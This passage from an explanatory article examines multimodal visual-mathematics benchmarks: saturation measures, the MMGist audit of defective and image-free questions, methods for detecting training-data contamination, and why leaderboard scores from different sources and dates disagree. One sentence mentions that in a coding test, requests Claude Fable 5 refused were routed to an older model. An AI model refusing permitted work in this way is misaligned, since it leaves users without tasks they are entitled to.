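The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and near 0 when the gap is large. Of 60 text-only benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high. The share was 43% for benchmarks less than two years old and 55% for those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the standard error used to calculate the index depends on the number of items. Keeping the test data private made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the benchmarks had private test data.

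Akhtar and colleagues calculate the index's standard error in an unusual way, replacing the number of items with its square root so that a few enormous tests do not dominate the results. This treats a test of 1,000 items as if it had about 32. For MathVista, the index is then 0.52, based on the gap between the first and fourth models in the table at the top of the November 2025 leaderboard. With the full 1,000 items, the index is practically zero, which means the test clearly separated those models.

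Akhtar and colleagues checked how much this choice matters. When they used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class, out of five, but their order from least to most saturated stayed much the same. Their comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than their finding that nearly half are saturated.

MathVista has since moved closer to saturation under either calculation. The score gap from first to third among Seed2.1-Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Seed 2.0 Pro gives an index of 0.63 with all 1,000 items and 0.99 with the square root. These values are only a rough guide because the scores come from different sources.

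Stanford AIMS, by contrast, lists MathVista's testmini as not saturated. Its page gives no criterion for saturation, but its data cover 263 models. Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on which models are being compared, because a question that all the leading models solve can still separate weaker ones.

A high score that has stopped rising can mean models have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, or it can mean they have reached the limit set by a faulty answer key. Someone has to read the answers still marked wrong to find out which.

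### The MMGist audit

Yuan and colleagues looked for both problems, along with questions that models can answer without the image. They audited 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks, including MathVista, MATH-Vision, DynaMath and LogicVista, and kept 7,262 of them as a new benchmark called MMGist:

| Filter | Items removed | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 23,250 |
| Text-only filter | 9,465 | 13,785 |
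| Saturation filter | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Defect filter | 1,569 | 7,262 |

For the text-only filter, five models answered each question eight times without its image. Yuan and colleagues removed a question if the models' average accuracy was above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions.

For the saturation filter, 12 models from five companies answered each question eight times with its image, for 96 responses per question. The filter removed questions with more than 90% correct responses, or at least 87 of the 96. About 11,600 questions in the original pool (49.7%) were above this threshold. The saturation filter removed fewer than 5,000 of these because the text-only filter had already removed the rest. Models therefore almost always answered correctly with the image on about 70% of the questions they could answer without it.

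The defect filter began with five warning signs in the responses. It flagged a question if any of these held:

- No model ever gave the reference answer.
- More than half of the responses agreed on a different answer.
- The most common answer had less than 1.5 times as many votes as the next.
- No answer reached half of the votes, or there were at least ten different answers.
- The software could find a final answer in fewer than half of the responses.

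These rules flagged 5,477 of the 8,831 remaining questions. Five models then judged each flagged question twice, the second time after seeing all five first verdicts. If at least three agreed on a defect, the question went to human experts, who confirmed 1,569 cases. These include wrong keys, ambiguous questions, and correct keys that the scoring software may fail to match with a correct response.

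The confirmed defects make up 6.7% of the original pool but 17.8% of the questions that reached the defect filter. A question that a dozen models almost always get right rarely has a wrong key, so removing easy questions raises the share of faulty ones among the rest. Making a benchmark harder by deleting its easy questions, without checking the key, will therefore increase its error rate.

Checking only the questions that no model solved would have missed most of the defective ones in the original pool, because at least 1,376 of the 1,569 had at least one response that earned credit. All 12 models failed 695 questions on every attempt, and Yuan and colleagues confirmed defects in 27.8% of these, or about 193. The other 500 or so may simply be hard.

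Much of the difficulty in the final set seems to be real, since extra reasoning raises scores and should not help much with a question whose answer key is wrong. Yuan and colleagues ran five models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On the group of science and mathematics questions that includes MathVista, MATH-Vision and DynaMath, the models' average score rose from 38.9% at low effort to 49.1% at high effort.

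The review by Yuan and colleagues probably missed some errors. When they sorted the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, they attributed every one to a failure of the model, such as faulty reasoning or a misread image, and had no category for faulty questions.

### The ranking after two-thirds of the questions had gone

The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, from 62.0% on the original pool to 41.7% on MMGist. Their order barely changed. Yuan and colleagues measured this with the *Spearman correlation*, which compares two rankings of the same models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n models and no ties, it is

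ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the number of places that model i moves. Squaring gives large moves more weight. For the 27 models, the squares add up to 50, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 50) / (27 × 728) = 0.98

The top three models kept their places, and 21 of the 27 moved by at most one place. This is a good argument for ordinary leaderboards, because removing more than two-thirds of the questions, for reasons that all sound serious, left the broad ranking intact.

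The correlation is high because MMGist is a subset of the original pool, so the same questions count toward both rankings, and because the models' scores vary widely, from 39.7% to 77.3% on the original pool. Correlations are lower among closely matched models. The models ranked fourth to eighth on the original pool scored within two points of each other. They also took fourth to eighth place on MMGist, but the correlation between their two orders is only 0.3.

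GPT-5, one of those five, fell from fifth to eighth, but it had led the three models that overtook it by only 0.4 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell the furthest, from 18th to 22nd. Small gaps between models do not explain its fall, because its score dropped by 28 points, compared with an average of 20.3. It led the open model Ovis2-16B by 5.8 points on the original pool but trailed it by 0.5 on MMGist.

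Yuan and colleagues also report that MMGist separates models 78% better, as measured by the *coefficient of variation* (the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean), which rose from 0.15 to 0.28. Most of that increase comes from the lower mean, since the standard deviation rose by only about 20%, from 9.6 to 11.5 points. MMGist also has 69% fewer questions, which increases the standard error of a score by roughly 80% if all questions count equally. It is therefore better value for its running cost, but the 78% does not mean that its ranking is more certain.

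### Filters that depend on models

Every step of the audit relied on models, and a different group of models would have removed different questions. The five models used for the text-only filter also appear in the final ranking. The filter deletes questions that they can answer without seeing the image, so it might lower their scores more than those of other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the five, and so was GPT-5-Mini, which fell two places. Of the other three, two rose and one kept its place. The five lost 20.8 points on average, almost the same as the average for all models, so the filter does not seem to have penalised them as a group.

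The saturation filter will also go out of date. Yuan and colleagues expect stronger models to saturate some of the questions they kept, and think these models may solve some that now look defective. They propose repeating the process with new models, but each repetition would produce a different test, so scores from two editions could not be compared directly.

*DatBench* (2026), a project by the company DatologyAI, audited 33 datasets, including MathVista, MATH-Vision, LogicVista and MathVerse, which MMGist does not cover. DatologyAI released a cleaned collection that leaves out questions it judged faulty or answerable without the image, and a smaller set of questions that best separate models from each other. Neither project audited We-Math.

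DatologyAI chose the smaller set using models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. A question that separates a weak small model from a strong one may be easy for every model at the top of a leaderboard. The set could therefore be very useful to someone training small models and still contain many questions that don't help compare the leading models.

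## Test questions in the training data

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A question that the model was trained on can be poor evidence of its ability, even if the question requires its image and has a correct reference answer.

Outsiders can seldom check for contamination directly, because many developers keep their training data secret. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) add that fully searching such huge datasets is too expensive even for the developers, and that the developers of many recent models don't report any attempt to remove test questions.

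### How a question reaches a model

An LMM usually learns in stages. Its language model first reads a very large amount of text, and the combined model then trains on images paired with text. Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, speak of *unimodal contamination* when the text of a test question is in the text-only data, with or without its answer. They speak of *cross-modal contamination* when the question and its image appear together in the later data. Looser kinds of overlap matter too, as the triangle problem shows:

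| What the training data contain | In the triangle problem | What the model could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The whole item | the text, the drawing and the answer 24 | the answer |
| Text or image alone | the question and a worked solution from a homework site, or the drawing with a caption | the answer without the drawing, or help in reading the drawing |
| A close variant | the same question about a 3-4-5 triangle | the method |
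| The source dataset | other problems from the collection that supplied this one | the style of the drawings, and perhaps the item itself |
| Data chosen to resemble the test | thousands of new right-triangle problems in the same format | practice |

Memorising whole test questions is clearly a problem. Training on similar questions is harder to object to, since students prepare for exams that way, but it still makes comparisons between models uneven. Song and colleagues added 2,000 questions from the official training portion of ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, to the training data of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model. Its score on the test portion rose from 61.4% to 64.3%, although it had not been trained on any of the test questions. A model without the extra training would look weaker by comparison, even if it were just as good at science.

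### Why visual mathematics is exposed

MATH-Vision consists of problems from public competitions, which tend to circulate with their solutions. We-Math and nearly half of MathVerse come from mathematics websites. LogicVista's questions come from restricted-access intelligence tests, so they were less likely to be in training data until the benchmark itself appeared online.

MathVista's private answers offer limited protection. About 88% of its 6,141 questions come from existing datasets that already had answers, so someone with those datasets could probably recover many of the hidden ones. The leaderboard also scores only the 1,000 testmini items, whose answers are public.

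The few geometry collections that benchmark builders keep reusing also supply training sets. Geometry3K, one of MathVerse's sources, is part of FineVision, a large public pool of training data for LMMs. Lin and colleagues drew on FineVision for their own training set, MMFineReason. They took about 9,000 samples labelled Geo3K and kept about 4,700 after discarding faulty and repetitive solutions. They then trained three small models on MMFineReason and tested them on MathVerse, where the largest scored 81.5%.

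The documented path from the source dataset to the test score shows that MathVerse and FineVision both draw on Geometry3K, but it doesn't show that they share any problems. MathVerse's Geometry3K problems could all come from a part of the dataset that FineVision leaves out. Checking this would require comparing the two sets problem by problem.

There is also some evidence against a large effect. Lin and colleagues trained a separate model on each part of their data. The one trained on Geo3K had one of the lowest averages on reasoning tests, 66.4, compared with 73.6 for the best. They attribute the low score to the narrow range of diagrams. An average over several tests could still hide a gain on MathVerse alone.

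### A leak with a visible effect

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepVision-103K*, report a clearer case. They trained the same small open model, MiMo-VL-7B, on four different training sets, including their own, and compared the results. M3CoT is a test of multi-step reasoning with images in several subjects:

| Training set | M3CoT | MMMU-Pro | We-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 70.0 | 60.7 | 74.4 |
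| MM-Eureka | 70.4 | 65.8 | 79.1 |
| MathBook | 70.2 | 63.5 | 77.2 |
| OpenMMReasoner | 78.2 | 66.8 | 83.5 |
| DeepVision-103K | 72.6 | 69.2 | 83.0 |

Training on the OpenMMReasoner data gave the model a score 5.6 points higher on M3CoT than training on DeepVision-103K, but 2.4 points lower on MMMU-Pro. The M3CoT gap is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In a footnote, Sun and colleagues explain the M3CoT score by noting that OpenMMReasoner includes a training set called ViRL39K, which includes M3CoT. They do not specify whether ViRL39K contains M3CoT's test questions or only its training questions, but the comparison is uneven either way.

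Anyone who adds ViRL39K to a training set also adds M3CoT, perhaps without noticing. MMFineReason also contains about 32,000 samples from ViRL39K, though Lin and colleagues do not use M3CoT as a test.

Training data from the same team as a test does not necessarily produce the largest gain on that test. MathBook and We-Math come from the same team, but MathBook raised the We-Math score the least of the four training sets.

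### Searching the training data for matches

The most direct method is to look for the test questions in the training data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LMMs-Eval*, did this for the LLaVA models, whose training data are public, and more than 20 benchmarks. LMMs-Eval is an evaluation harness, and the search covered text and images separately:

1. For text, the tool looks for any run of eight consecutive words that a benchmark question shares with the training data.
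2. It ignores runs that occur more than ten times in the training data, and runs that overlap too much with those, because stock phrases prove nothing.
3. For images, it converts each picture into a sequence of 32 codes and looks for eight in a row that match, which corresponds to about a quarter of the picture.

Four benchmarks, including the chart-reading test ChartQA, had an overlap above 20%. LLaVA's developers had used the training portions of all four. The search also found identical images, similar images, and questions with the same structure about different images.

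In the triangle problem, "Triangle ABC has a right angle at B" is eight words long, so any textbook exercise that opens this way would count as a match, whatever it goes on to ask, unless the phrase were common enough for the tool to ignore. Drawings can also produce false matches, since two right triangles with different labels look nearly identical but have different answers. The text search would miss a translated or reworded copy of the question, and the image search might miss a redrawn triangle. Nobody can run either search without access to the training data.

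Builders of training sets have access to the data and can check it for test questions. Sun and colleagues started with 3.3 million school problems and kept the 880,000 that required the image and had a single checkable answer. They then removed problems that a small model solved in all eight attempts or in none. Finally, they removed those in which Gemini 3 Flash found a wrong answer, garbled text or a mismatched image. This left 77,000 mathematics problems, and they added 26,000 visual puzzles. None of these filters compares the problems with We-Math, MATH-Vision, MathVerse or LogicVista, the visual mathematics tests on which they report their results.

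As Lin and colleagues describe it, their pipeline has no step that looks for test questions. They search for repeated word sequences only to catch a model that has started to repeat itself, and discard a worked solution if a run of 50 words occurs in it at least three times. Their other filters check format, length, correctness and difficulty.

This means that a reader cannot assume the two training sets are free of test items. It is not evidence that either set contains any, and somebody may have cleaned the source collections earlier. Removing test items from training data is a familiar practice in text-only mathematics, where the title of *DeepMath-103K*, a training set that Sun and colleagues cite, describes it as decontaminated.

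### Shuffling the answer options

Other methods need only the model's answers. Song and colleagues propose moving the correct option of a multiple-choice question to a different letter. A model that has memorised "the answer is A" should then do worse. Their main measure is

Δ = accuracy after shuffling − accuracy before shuffling

A second measure is the share of questions that the model got right before the shuffle and wrong after it. This share can be large even when Δ is near zero.

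To test the method, they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with 1,340 ScienceQA test questions mixed into its data. A clean version scored about 61% with or without shuffling. Three contaminated versions averaged 70.4% on the original order and 67.4% on the shuffled one. The method detected the leak, but about two-thirds of the nine-point inflation remained after shuffling. The contaminated models had evidently learned the content of many answers, not just their letters.

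Park and colleagues found a starker example with circular evaluation, which rotates the answer options. On questions from MMStar, rotation lowered the score of a clean Qwen2-VL-7B by 6.1 points. It lowered the score of a version that had trained on the test three times by 6.3 points, from 99.0% to 92.7%. The two drops were too similar to show which model had trained on the test.

Song and colleagues also applied shuffling to 12 real models from 2024 or earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest drops on ScienceQA, 5.3 points on the training portion and 2.4 on the test portion. The paper's figures imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 1.3 points, so the larger drop is well beyond chance and the smaller one is borderline. The paper's thresholds for leakage are low. A drop of 0.2 points, or about three questions out of 1,340, counts as "minor" leakage.

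Even a reliable drop in score after shuffling the answer options may come from a model's preference for certain letters rather than memory of the original order. On MMStar, the open model Yi-VL-6B *gained* 5.2 points from shuffling, more than three standard errors. A letter preference can explain that gain, while memory cannot, and the same preference could produce a drop in another model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the test can also miss contamination, because a developer who shuffles the options during training will defeat it. The test does not apply to most DynaMath questions, which have no options to shuffle.

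### Comparing a model with the language model inside it

If a question needs its image, nobody should be able to answer it from the text. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced MMStar, builds a leakage measure on this idea. It compares an LMM that receives no image with the language model from which its developers built it:

Leakage signal = LMM's score without images − language model's score

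If an LMM tested without images scores higher than its language model, which has never trained on images, the increase suggests that the LMM picked up something during multimodal training, possibly the test questions. On MathVista's testmini, the 7-billion-parameter model InternLM2-XC2 scored 29.4% without images, its language model scored 18.9%, and random choice would get 17.9%. The 10.5-point gap between the two models is more than five standard errors and the largest on MathVista among the ten LMMs compared. GPT-4V's gap was 1.2 points, and LLaVA-1.5 scored slightly below its language model.

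Higher scores without images are evidence of leakage, but multimodal training also teaches a model how to answer this kind of question. In the paper's most striking case, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, 17.9 points above its language model. When the researchers gave that language model two worked examples, partly to stop it from refusing to answer, its score rose from 25.7% to 35.1%, which removes about half of the apparent leakage. For InternLM2-XC2 on MathVista, the same change only reduces the gap from 10.5 points to 9.0, so familiarity with the question format explains less of that gap. The model may still have learned which answers are common in such datasets, as the text-only model did on VSI-Bench.

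The measure can also fail to detect a leak. Park and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMStar three times. The model's score with images rose by 13 points while its score without them fell by 11, perhaps because it had memorized the answers together with the images.

### Changing what the image shows

Park and colleagues therefore change the picture so that a different answer becomes correct. One of their examples is a photograph of a road with a speed limit sign. The new version has the same composition but a different number on the sign, so a model that remembers the old answer will get it wrong. The procedure is as follows:

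1. Pick one of the wrong options at random as the new correct answer.
2. Ask GPT-4o for a detailed description of the picture that would make this answer true.
3. Generate a new image from the description, using the outlines of the original to preserve its layout.
4. Discard any image that does not have one clear answer.
5. Compare the model's accuracy on the original and new images, and flag the model if it does worse on the new ones.

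They tested the method on models that they had contaminated themselves. The MMStar results for clean models and for models that had gone through the test three times in ordinary training are:

| Model | Original images | New images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, clean | 37.8 | 69.3 | +31.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, contaminated | 50.7 | 37.0 | −13.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0 | 78.2 | +16.2 |
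| Qwen2-VL-7B, contaminated | 99.0 | 56.0 | −43.0 |

In this experiment, the method flagged every contaminated model and neither of the two clean ones. It also flagged models trained on reworded questions, though one of the differences was then only about a point. In another experiment, it still flagged the models when the test questions were a small part of a mixture with four other benchmarks, including MathVista.

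Clean models do so much better on the new images because the changes often make the important detail larger and clearer. This protects clean models from being wrongly flagged, but it also makes the method insensitive to a partial leak. Park and colleagues tested only leaks of a whole benchmark. Suppose Qwen2-VL had memorised only some of MMStar, and behaved like the contaminated version on those questions and like the clean version on the rest. The difference would turn negative only once it had memorised about 27% of the questions. For LLaVA, the figure would be about 70%.

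Mathematics also poses a practical difficulty, because image generators have trouble with text and complicated geometry. Fewer than 500 of MMStar's 1,500 questions remained after filtering. A geometry diagram with a slightly wrong angle would be useless, but a program can draw exact figures, and Park and colleagues say that their approach works with any reliable way of varying the image. In the triangle problem, a program could change the label on AC from 10 cm to 6.5 cm. BC would then be 2.5 cm and the area 7.5 square centimetres, and the arithmetic would be only a little harder. A model that still answered 24 would not be using the label. It might have memorised the item or assumed a 6-8-10 triangle, and the test could not show which.

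### When a leak changes a score or a rank

All of these methods look for signs that a model has seen the test. Whether its score is too high is a separate matter. Let c be the share of items that leaked, p the model's chance of solving those items without the leak, and q its chance of answering them correctly with it. Then

Inflation = c × (q − p)

A leak has no effect on the score if q equals p, either because the model could already solve the items or because it did not remember them. Park and colleagues produced such a case when they mixed RealWorldQA, a test about everyday photographs, into the 665,000 examples of LLaVA-1.5-7B's normal training data and trained the model on the mixture for one pass. The model scored 51.8% on the 440 leaked questions, compared with 52.0% for a version trained without them. Their method still flagged the model because its score dropped 1.8 points on the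 new images, but that is a difference of only eight questions, well within chance.

Qwen2-VL is at the other extreme, where its score rose from 62% to 99% after three passes of training on MMStar alone. In most large models, a test question is one item among billions, so contamination is probably closer to the first case unless copies of the question appear on many websites or a developer trains on it repeatedly and late in training.

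Contamination changes the order of two models only if it inflates their scores by different amounts, and competing models may have been trained on the same websites. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which contamination raised larger models' scores more, which is one reason to doubt that the effects always cancel. It also cites the Llama 2 developers' finding that more than 16% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used text benchmark, were contaminated. That figure gives c but not the number of points the model gained.

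A small amount of score inflation can change a close ranking. In the November 2025 table, GPT-5 trails Seed1.5-VL by a total of 2.6 points across the six tests. If a model could solve 80% of MathVista's 1,000 items unaided and remembered the answer to every leaked one, a leak of 130 items would raise its MathVista score by 2.6 points. The published scores give no evidence that this happened to either model, but none of the detection methods could rule out a leak of that size.

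### Generated, fresh and private questions

Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that an evaluation can't combine wide coverage, low cost and freedom from contamination. A fixed set of public benchmarks is broad and cheap but open to contamination. Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to their own questions, is broad and hard to contaminate but needs tens of thousands of human judgements. One of the team's partial solutions, LMMs-Eval Lite, cuts the cost by keeping a representative sample of each large benchmark. Across six versions of LLaVA, its scores on four benchmarks correlated with the full scores at 0.87 to 0.99. The sampled questions are still public, so they can still end up in training data.

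The team's LiveBench instead addresses contamination by drawing its questions from recent pages of more than 60 news outlets and from online forums. A model reads screenshots of the pages and helps to turn them into questions. *LiveXiv* (2024), which builds questions from new scientific papers, argues that LiveBench is hard to expand because it relies on people to check the questions. Neither benchmark's sources are well suited to school mathematics. New papers could supply charts and graphs like some of those in MathVista, but a news page rarely contains a geometry problem with a known answer.

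Competitions supply new mathematics problems with reliable answers every year, but in small numbers. Sun and colleagues also test their models on two American competitions from 2025, one of them through MathArena, a project that evaluates language models on recent contests. Each competition has 30 problems, which gives a standard error of 8.4 points at a score of 70%. A visual test could use only the problems that have a picture, and even if every problem qualified, both competitions together would take about 17 years to match the size of MathVista's testmini. The problems also remain unseen by models only until developers next collect training data.

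Generated variants are far more plentiful. DynaMath's programs can produce new numbers and figures for each run, so a memorised answer is no use. But the programs are public, so a developer could run them thousands of times and train on the results, much as Brown and colleagues did with new questions from VSI-Bench's templates. A maintainer could keep some of the programs secret, but then others could not check them.

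Private tests in general have the same drawback. Outsiders can't find out whether the questions need their images, whether the answer key is right or how much of the test is mathematics. Expert review can miss many errors, as it did with FrontierMath, and nobody outside can look for them in a fully private test. The questions aren't completely secret either, because to test a commercial model, the evaluator normally sends every question, without the answers, to the company that runs it.

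### VLMEvalKit's closed test

Duan and colleagues introduced a private test of this kind to prevent contamination. It covers perception, spatial understanding, charts and other infographics, reasoning, and creative tasks. The results up to February 2026 include ten models, with these scores for reasoning:

| Model | Reasoning score | Correct answers, if there are 160 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.25 | 106 |
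| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.75 | 102 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro and Kimi K2.5 | 58.13 | 93 |
| Ovis2.6-30B-A3B | 54.37 | 87 |
| Step3-VL-10B | 51.88 | 83 |
| SenseNova-V6.5-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.25 | 82 |
| GLM-4.6V and GPT-5.4 | 45.62 | 73 |

Duan and colleagues do not give the number of questions. The figure of 160 is inferred from the scores, which are all multiples of 1/160, apart from rounding. This pattern would be almost impossible by chance. The scores in the perception and infographic columns are all whole numbers, as they would be on tests of 100 questions. A more complicated scoring rule could also produce these patterns.

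With 160 questions, each score has a standard error of almost four points. Gemini's 8.1-point lead over Seed 2.0 Pro and Kimi K2.5 is only 1.5 times the standard error of the difference, so the top four are practically tied. Its 20.6-point lead over GPT-5.4 is nearly four times the standard error of the difference and needs an explanation other than chance.

GPT-5.4's low rank on the closed test does not establish contamination. OpenAI's GPT-5 ranks second on the public reasoning tests, but it is a different model, and none of the ten models in the closed test appears in the November table. GPT-5.4 also trails Gemini by 28 points on perception and 18 on infographics, so the cause may be something general, such as weaker vision, a low reasoning setting or a problem in reading its answers. The closed questions may also test different skills from the public ones, and a model that excels at competition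 geometry could rank lower on a test with more puzzles.

SenseNova-V6.5-Pro is the only model that also appears in the public general-purpose table, where it ranked first in September 2025 and had the highest MathVista score, 82.8%. Its tie for seventh place on closed reasoning is not directly comparable with that ranking, because nearly all of its rivals on the closed test are different models, many of them newer.

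A contaminated model should lose more points than a clean one when both go from an old public test to a new one of similar content and difficulty, under the same settings. Evaluators could check for this by running Seed1.5-VL, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on closed questions matched to MathVista. With 1,000 public questions, 160 closed ones and scores around 75%, two models' drops would have to differ by about ten points for the difference to be reliable, or about seven if the evaluators compared the models question by question. They would miss smaller differences in contamination, including any that could reorder the top three.

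## Why scores from different dates and sources do not line up

The Open LMM Reasoning Leaderboard can keep its name while its maintainers change the list of models, the exact model versions, the harness, the judge, the set of six benchmarks, or the release used for each benchmark. Scores from different sources can also differ in any of these.

### What can change under one name

Duan and colleagues' latest published reasoning table stops at November 21, 2025. Their report cites a paper from April 2026, so they revised the text months later but did not extend the table. It lacks GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which are all in their closed test of February 2026. It also predates Kimi K3, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were available by July 2026, and Gemini 4 Carbon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, available by November 2026.

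The same model name can refer to different versions. The table labels GPT-5 with a release date, August 7, 2025, but gives no date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released several versions of that model during 2025, so a reader can't tell which one OpenCompass ran. A score listed under one name can also come from two models. In one of the coding tests that Moonshot AI used to compare Kimi K3 with its rivals, any request that Claude Fable 5 refused went to Claude Opus 4.8, so part of Claude Fable 5's score may come from the older model.

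VLMEvalKit's maintainers revised the harness in August and September 2025, after some models in the November table had come out. The judge model can also change if its provider updates or withdraws it. The maintainers could rescore saved responses after such a change, but the table doesn't show whether they have.

Benchmarks also get new releases, as FrontierMath did when Epoch AI corrected its answer key. The set of tests behind an average can change too. VLMEvalKit's maintainers announced support for We-Math and LogicVista in February 2025, so an average from before then probably covers different tests from a later one.

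### MATH-Vision from 24% to 95.8%

Following one benchmark over time avoids the problem of a changing suite, but the people running it and their settings still change. These are some of the highest scores on MATH-Vision at different dates:

| Date | Model | Score | Who ran it | Known settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | GPT-4V | 24.0 | the benchmark's team | prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning |
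| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 72.0 | OpenCompass | VLMEvalKit, reasoning effort not given |
| 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 87.4 | Moonshot AI | up to 98,304 tokens, average of three runs, no tools |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 94.3 | Moonshot AI | maximum effort, average of three runs, no tools |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.8 | published by Moonshot AI | maximum effort, average of three runs, no tools |

The first score comes from MATH-Vision's own page, which also lists GPT-4V at 22.8% without the step-by-step prompt. GPT-4o raised the best score to 30.4% in May 2024. The Kimi K2.6 score comes from *Kimi K2.6*, a copy of Moonshot's model card on Hugging Face, and the last two come from the Kimi K3 announcement on Kimi, Moonshot's product site.

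Most of the rise must be real progress. Differences in prompts, graders and token limits can change a score by several points, and occasionally by more than ten, but nothing suggests they could change it by 70. Leaked questions may account for some of the rise, because MATH-Vision has been public since 2024.

Smaller differences across dates are much harder to interpret. Moonshot's model card lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 71.2% without tools, slightly below the 72.0% that OpenCompass recorded for GPT-5 the year before. A different organisation ran each model with its own settings, so the gap doesn't show that the newer model is worse at visual mathematics. Opus 4.6 can be compared with GPT-5.4, which scored 92.0% on the same card, because Moonshot reran both under the conditions it used for its own model.

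Moonshot's two tables report the same benchmark, and both average three runs, but no model appears in both. If one did, its two scores would show whether Moonshot's setup had changed between the tables. Without that check, part of the 6.9-point gain from Kimi K2.6 to Kimi K3 could come from a change in setup.

### The same model in two places

Four models appear both on MATH-Vision's page and in the November table:

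| Model | MATH-Vision's page | November table | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 69.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 0.0 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 68.7 | 67.3 | −1.4 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 48.6 | 51.5 | +2.9 |

The 68.7% for Seed1.5-VL is probably ByteDance's own result, because the page dates it to May 12, 2025, and ByteDance published its technical report on the model that month. OpenCompass's independent result was 1.4 points lower, a difference of about 43 problems. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference is about 128 problems. Both sources seem to have used the full test, so the choice of problems probably doesn't explain either gap.

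GPT-5's matching scores are weaker confirmation than they appear, because both may come from the same measurement. The page gives the same date, August 26, 2025, for six models from several companies, including GPT-5. Somebody may have submitted these results together from a single comparison table, and the GPT-5 score in that table may have come from OpenCompass.

These differences are large enough to change the rankings. If OpenCompass replaced its MATH-Vision scores with those from the benchmark's page, Gemini 2.5 Pro's six-test average would rise from 72.5 to 73.2, moving it past GPT-5 into second place.

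An outside run can also score higher than the developer's. SGLang's *Kimi K2.6*, a guide to running the model with the SGLang software, reports 96.9% on GPQA Diamond, a text-only test of advanced science questions. Moonshot, the model's developer, reports 90.5%. The outside run allowed up to 131,072 tokens per response, while Moonshot set a limit of 98,304 for its reasoning tests.

A more likely explanation is that the outside run was unfinished. The plan was to ask 198 questions four times each, for 792 responses, but the score covers only the first 553. Hard questions usually take a model longer, so the 239 missing responses may well be to the hardest ones. If Kimi K2.6 got 76% of those responses right, its score on the complete run would match Moonshot's 90.5%. The guide labels the result as partial, but a site that copied only the percentage would omit that warning.

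### Tables built from several sources

Running every rival model again is expensive, so researchers often copy older scores and run only their own model. In *Vision-G1*, Zha, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on problems from 46 datasets. They took baseline scores for the models they compared it with from benchmark papers, model papers and leaderboards, and ran the tests themselves where scores were missing.

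An improvement claimed from such a table has two parts:

Claimed gain = real gain + effect of different settings

The second part disappears only if both models ran under the same conditions. It can favour either model, but there are reasons to expect it to favour the new one. The new model's developers have usually spent more time getting its prompts and answer extraction to work, and older baselines may come from software with stricter answer matching.

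Zha and colleagues report that Vision-G1, which they trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scores 31.3% on MATH-Vision, 6.2 points above the original model's 25.1%. According to the table's caption, both scores are from the small subset of 304 problems. But no single run on that subset could score 25.1%, because 76 correct answers make 25.0% and 77 make 25.3%. MATH-Vision's page lists Qwen2.5-VL-7B at exactly 25.1% on the full 3,040 problems. The comparison therefore seems to be between a new score on the subset and an old score on the full test. Vision-G1 may still be better, but some of the 6.2-point gain could exist because the subset is easier for it than the full test.

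Their DynaMath column has a more visible fault. InternVL2.5-78B, a large open model, scores 19.2, while the much smaller InternVL2.5-8B scores 39.1. The large model's score is probably worst-case accuracy, while the small one's is average-case accuracy. Because the table averages five tests, a DynaMath score that is 30 points too low lowers a model's overall average by six points.

*Insight-V++* (2026), a later paper on training models for visual reasoning, has baseline scores for what appear to be the same open models:

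| Model | MathVerse, *Vision-G1* | MathVerse, *Insight-V++* | LogicVista, *Vision-G1* | LogicVista, *Insight-V++* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 54.2 | 46.4 | 46.6 | 42.7 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | 50.7 | 42.9 | 48.0 | 42.7 |
| MM-Eureka-7B | 50.3 | 45.4 | 46.2 | 46.3 |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | 47.9 | 38.1 | – | 44.5 |

Vision-G1 scores 51.9 on MathVerse. It leads ThinkLite-VL by 1.2 points using the ThinkLite-VL score that Zha and colleagues report, and would lead by 9.0 points using the score in *Insight-V++*. Their choice of source makes their own model look less impressive here, so mixing sources does not always favor the new model.

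The MathVerse scores might come from different versions of the problems, but LogicVista has only one version and a simple scoring rule, and the order of the models still changes. ThinkLite-VL is ahead of MM-Eureka by 1.8 points in one paper and behind by 3.6 in the other. Each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, but that mostly reflects the choice of questions, which was the same in both papers. Differences in prompts, answer extraction or randomness in the models' responses must therefore account for most of the disagreement.

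### Reasoning effort, length and repeated attempts

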